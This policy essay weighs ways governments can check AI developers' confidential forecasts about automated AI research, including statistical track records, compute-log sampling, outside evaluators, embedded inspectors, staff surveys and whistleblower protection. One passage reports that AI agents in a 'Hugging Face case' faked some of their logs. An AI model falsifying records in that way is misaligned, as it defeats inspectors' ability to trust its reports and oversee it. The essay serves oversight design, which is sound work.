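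Even with 83 questions, officials would catch the shading only about half the time, when the observed share fell below 60%. They would need about 160 questions for an 80% chance of catching it.

One developer's milestones provide far fewer answers. If a company answered one question on each of the EU code's four risks twice a year, officials would have eight answers a year.

| What the developer believes when it reports 0.49 | Independent questions needed for a gap of two standard errors | Years at eight questions a year |
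|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | About 280 | 35 |
| 0.60 | About 80 | 10 |
| 0.70 | About 23 | 3 |
| 0.90 | About 6 | Less than 1 |

The answers would not be independent either, since one unexpectedly strong model could cross several tiers at once. If the outcomes within each round of four had a correlation of 0.5, officials would need 2.5 times as many questions, which would take about 26 years instead of ten.

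A track record can therefore expose gross shading but not mild shading. It also measures accuracy rather than honesty. A developer that reported 0.49 out of sincere but mistaken belief has the same record as one that reported 0.49 while believing 0.6. An honest warning can also look wrong because officials acted on it and prevented the event.

Officials could also ask for forecasts that can be checked soon, such as benchmark scores and release dates. Asking for 20 a quarter would give them 80 in a year. But a developer has less reason to slant these forecasts. As with the German banks, a good record on them would not prove that the more consequential forecasts were honest.

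### Plans and purchases

A government can compare a developer's forecasts with its spending, which gives some evidence of what the developer believes. Suppose a developer reports a 10% chance that its next model will be able to run research projects by itself, but has paid $300 million to reserve computing capacity that will be worth $1 billion if the model can do this and nothing if it can't. The purchase makes sense only if the developer puts the chance above 30%, so its report is hard to believe. The purchase would not expose a developer that believed 60% and reported 49%, because both figures are above 30%.

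Staffing can also indicate whether a report is candid. IFP wants developers to disclose how their research headcount is changing and how they divide computing power between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people. A developer that predicts little automation but has stopped hiring researchers should be able to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as a shortage of money.

Officials can also compare a company's confidential report with what it tells investors, who can sue if it misleads them. A prospectus that describes automated research as central to the company's plans would be hard to reconcile with a confidential forecast that such research is unlikely. However, prospectuses mostly list possible events without indicating how likely they are.

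Officials can test a report most directly by comparing it with forecasts the company made for its own use, like those Anthropic shared with METR. If a research team told the board in March that an outcome was 60% likely, and the company told the government in April that it was 45% likely, officials could ask what had changed. A company could avoid the question if it stopped writing its forecasts down, but that would make its training runs harder to plan.

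### Measures that an inspector can recount

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes filings that centre on figures an examiner can audit, mainly the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, but only as a supplement.

These figures are easier to check than forecasts because an inspector could draw a large enough sample in one visit instead of waiting ten years for outcomes. About 80 computing jobs, drawn at random from the logs with larger jobs more likely to be picked, are enough to tell a true share of 60% from a reported 49% at two standard errors. Doing so at four standard errors would take about 330 jobs.

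A developer can still manipulate the definition of "autonomous". If an employee clicks "approve" on each experiment an AI system designs, the company might classify the work as human-directed. ARI's blueprint would therefore require developers to report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and would set conditions for counting that review as meaningful. One condition is that the supervisor receives outputs slowly enough to assess each one. An employee who approves 2,000 outputs in an eight-hour day spends about 14 seconds on each, which would probably not meet that condition.

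The sample can also mislead if the logs are false or incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had faked some of them. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. An inspector who left after the planned two days would have worked from incomplete data even if OpenAI had not lied.

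### Records and false statements

ARI's penalty for failing to keep records helps enforce its penalty for knowingly false statements, because a company could otherwise delete the logs that contradicted its report. An inspector can prove that records are missing without proving what they contained.

The ban on false statements works well for facts. If a developer reports that 20% of its research computing was autonomous and its own dashboard showed 45%, the inspector only needs to show that whoever signed the report had seen the dashboard. The ban works less well for forecasts, because managers can nearly always point to some reason for the figure they gave.

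A government can narrow this gap by requiring facts alongside the forecast. In the earlier example, the researchers' average was 60% and an executive submitted 45%. The government could use the form to ask for all the internal estimates from the past six months, who made them, and whether anyone changed the final figure. The executive could still submit 45%, but would have to disclose the researchers' estimates or make a statement that an inspector could prove false. A company might ask only its more sceptical researchers for estimates, so the government should also ask how it chose which researchers to ask.

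Errors in such filings are inevitable, and without protection for good-faith corrections, an employee who found that last quarter's figure was wrong would have a reason to keep quiet. But a developer could abuse the protection by filing a low figure and correcting it only when an inspection was coming. A law could prevent this by ending the protection once the regulator has asked about the figure. A developer that has only revised its expectations has no error to correct and should be free to file a new forecast.

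### What outside evaluators can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today can therefore find mistakes and weak arguments, but it could miss a determined attempt to mislead.

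METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence that included five passages removed from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its assessment most depended, but could not publish the answers. Written answers like these give an evaluator something to hold the company to later, but they are still the company's own claims.

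### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the evaluation. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices would carry information to rivals.

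Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

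Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic set out on 15 October. In November OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
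| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Its findings, with redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with redactions it can publicly challenge |
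| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Its findings on released models, with redactions at OpenAI's request |

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model governments know least about. Transluce cannot publish those results, but the full version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

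Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

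An evaluator can make redactions less of a problem by publicly assessing them. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and published its opinion of all five redactions. It concluded that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

For confidential reporting, it matters more whether the evaluator can tell the government what it found. A law could override any contract that prevents an evaluator from giving the government its full findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should receive unredacted reports in some cases. But a developer might then show a volunteer evaluator less.

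Evaluators also have a reason to hold back, because they need the companies to invite them again. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of deterring developers from using outside evaluators had affected their judgement when they wrote and redacted the report. In its report on four developers' internal models, METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

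### Officials inside the companies

IFP recommends that CAISI place its own staff inside frontier developers. ARI proposes a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An official who attends planning meetings for months can hear what managers expect before anyone edits it into a report. A later audit cannot fully reconstruct what they said in those meetings. Managers can discuss sensitive matters elsewhere, but they would find it hard to run a large research programme for long on assumptions that differ from those in the official meetings.

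Officials who work beside a company's staff may grow too close to them, as happened at the FAA office that oversaw Southwest Airlines. ARI would rotate its examiners and restrict their job moves to and from the companies they examine. Examiners would also learn a great deal about unreleased models, so a developer would want firm limits on which other officials they could tell.

### Asking the staff

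A government can also survey a developer's researchers directly. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random and asks each, in confidence, how likely the next model is to cross a danger threshold within a year. If their answers typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average is two points. An average of 60% would then be more than five standard errors above a company forecast of 49%. A survey is much faster than checking a track record because it compares the report with what researchers believe now rather than with later events. It is also much easier to keep one researcher among 100 anonymous than one company among five.

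A gap between the company's figure and its employees' would give officials a specific question to ask, but it would not prove that the company had lied. Managers may know about delays or test results that most researchers don't, and may honestly disagree with their staff. Employees who own shares may want the same figure as the company does, so agreement would not prove that the report was candid.

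The sample of employees has to be random. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up about 8 to 10% of all frontier staff, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The letter shows that many employees will state their views in public, but it is little evidence of what the other roughly 90% think.

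An employee who knows that a report is misleading needs legal protection to say so. According to IFP, California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for reports of security weaknesses, legal violations and dangers to the public. A slanted forecast may not fit any of these categories unless the law forbids it. A rule against knowingly false forecasts could be useful even if prosecutors rarely won a case, because an employee who reported a breach would be reporting a legal violation.

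### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

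The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. It reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help with the investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

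The company says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it parted ways with them.

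The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang was told that the reason was repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and says OpenAI had granted that access and did not remove it when asked. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

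The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. They feared that the company would use the dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors, including METR.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. If employees can't tell which conversations are safe, the cautious ones will avoid them all. A law creating a channel for employees should name the people they may contact, say what they may share, and provide an approved way to send it. An employer could still punish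 a leak to a rival or a reporter, but not a message sent through the channel.

### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

If reporting is voluntary, a company can stop when it has bad news. A law can require reports, but it can't easily make the company include the doubts and half-formed worries that would help officials most.

Aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reporting because each suits a different kind of information. American airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents, because accidents are hard to hide and investigators need to know about every one. Pilots choose whether to tell NASA about a misheard clearance, since often nobody else knows about it and a legal duty would be hard to enforce. Europe also has both systems, and uses voluntary reporting for events that aren't on the compulsory list.

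Governments can divide AI reports in a similar way. They can require incident reports, computing shares, existing internal forecasts and the records behind them, because an inspector can check whether a company has handed them over. Employees' near misses and researchers' private doubts are better suited to a voluntary channel with strong protection. A developer's official forecast falls between the two. A duty to file stops the developer from staying silent, and the attached records make it riskier to slant the forecast, but officials will probably learn more about the reasoning from a voluntary conversation.

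The US Defense Department's contracts with frontier developers called for "risk forecasting" to help it avoid "strategic surprise", according to the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and prefers independent assessment. A company that sells the department its models may well be tempted to predict dangers that those models can address. But an independent assessor cannot know a company's plans without its cooperation, so the department would do better to buy the forecasts and pay someone else to check them.

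### Whether inspection destroys trust

Inspection could make reports less candid. Pilots might write less freely if NASA's analysts could check their accounts with other people. A developer would have a similar reason to admit less if it expected inspectors to follow up on every admission.

The reply is that a credible threat of inspection makes concealment riskier and so can increase self-reporting, although the environmental studies disagreed about this.

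Whether inspections discourage candid reporting probably depends on what triggers them. Suppose a visit costs a developer $1 million in lost time. If inspectors visit every company that reports a problem and a quarter of the others, reporting adds $750,000 to a company's expected costs. If they instead visit a quarter of all companies at random, reporting adds nothing, and a company that conceals a problem still faces a one in four chance of a visit. With only about five developers, a government could inspect all of them on a fixed schedule. It would still need to visit quickly after a report of serious danger, so companies would still face some penalty for reporting the most serious problems.

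Inspectors also don't need to see everything that employees or researchers report in confidence. They can compare a company's filings with its logs while a separate recipient holds the voluntary reports. The FAA similarly inspects airlines without knowing which pilots have sent safety reports to NASA.
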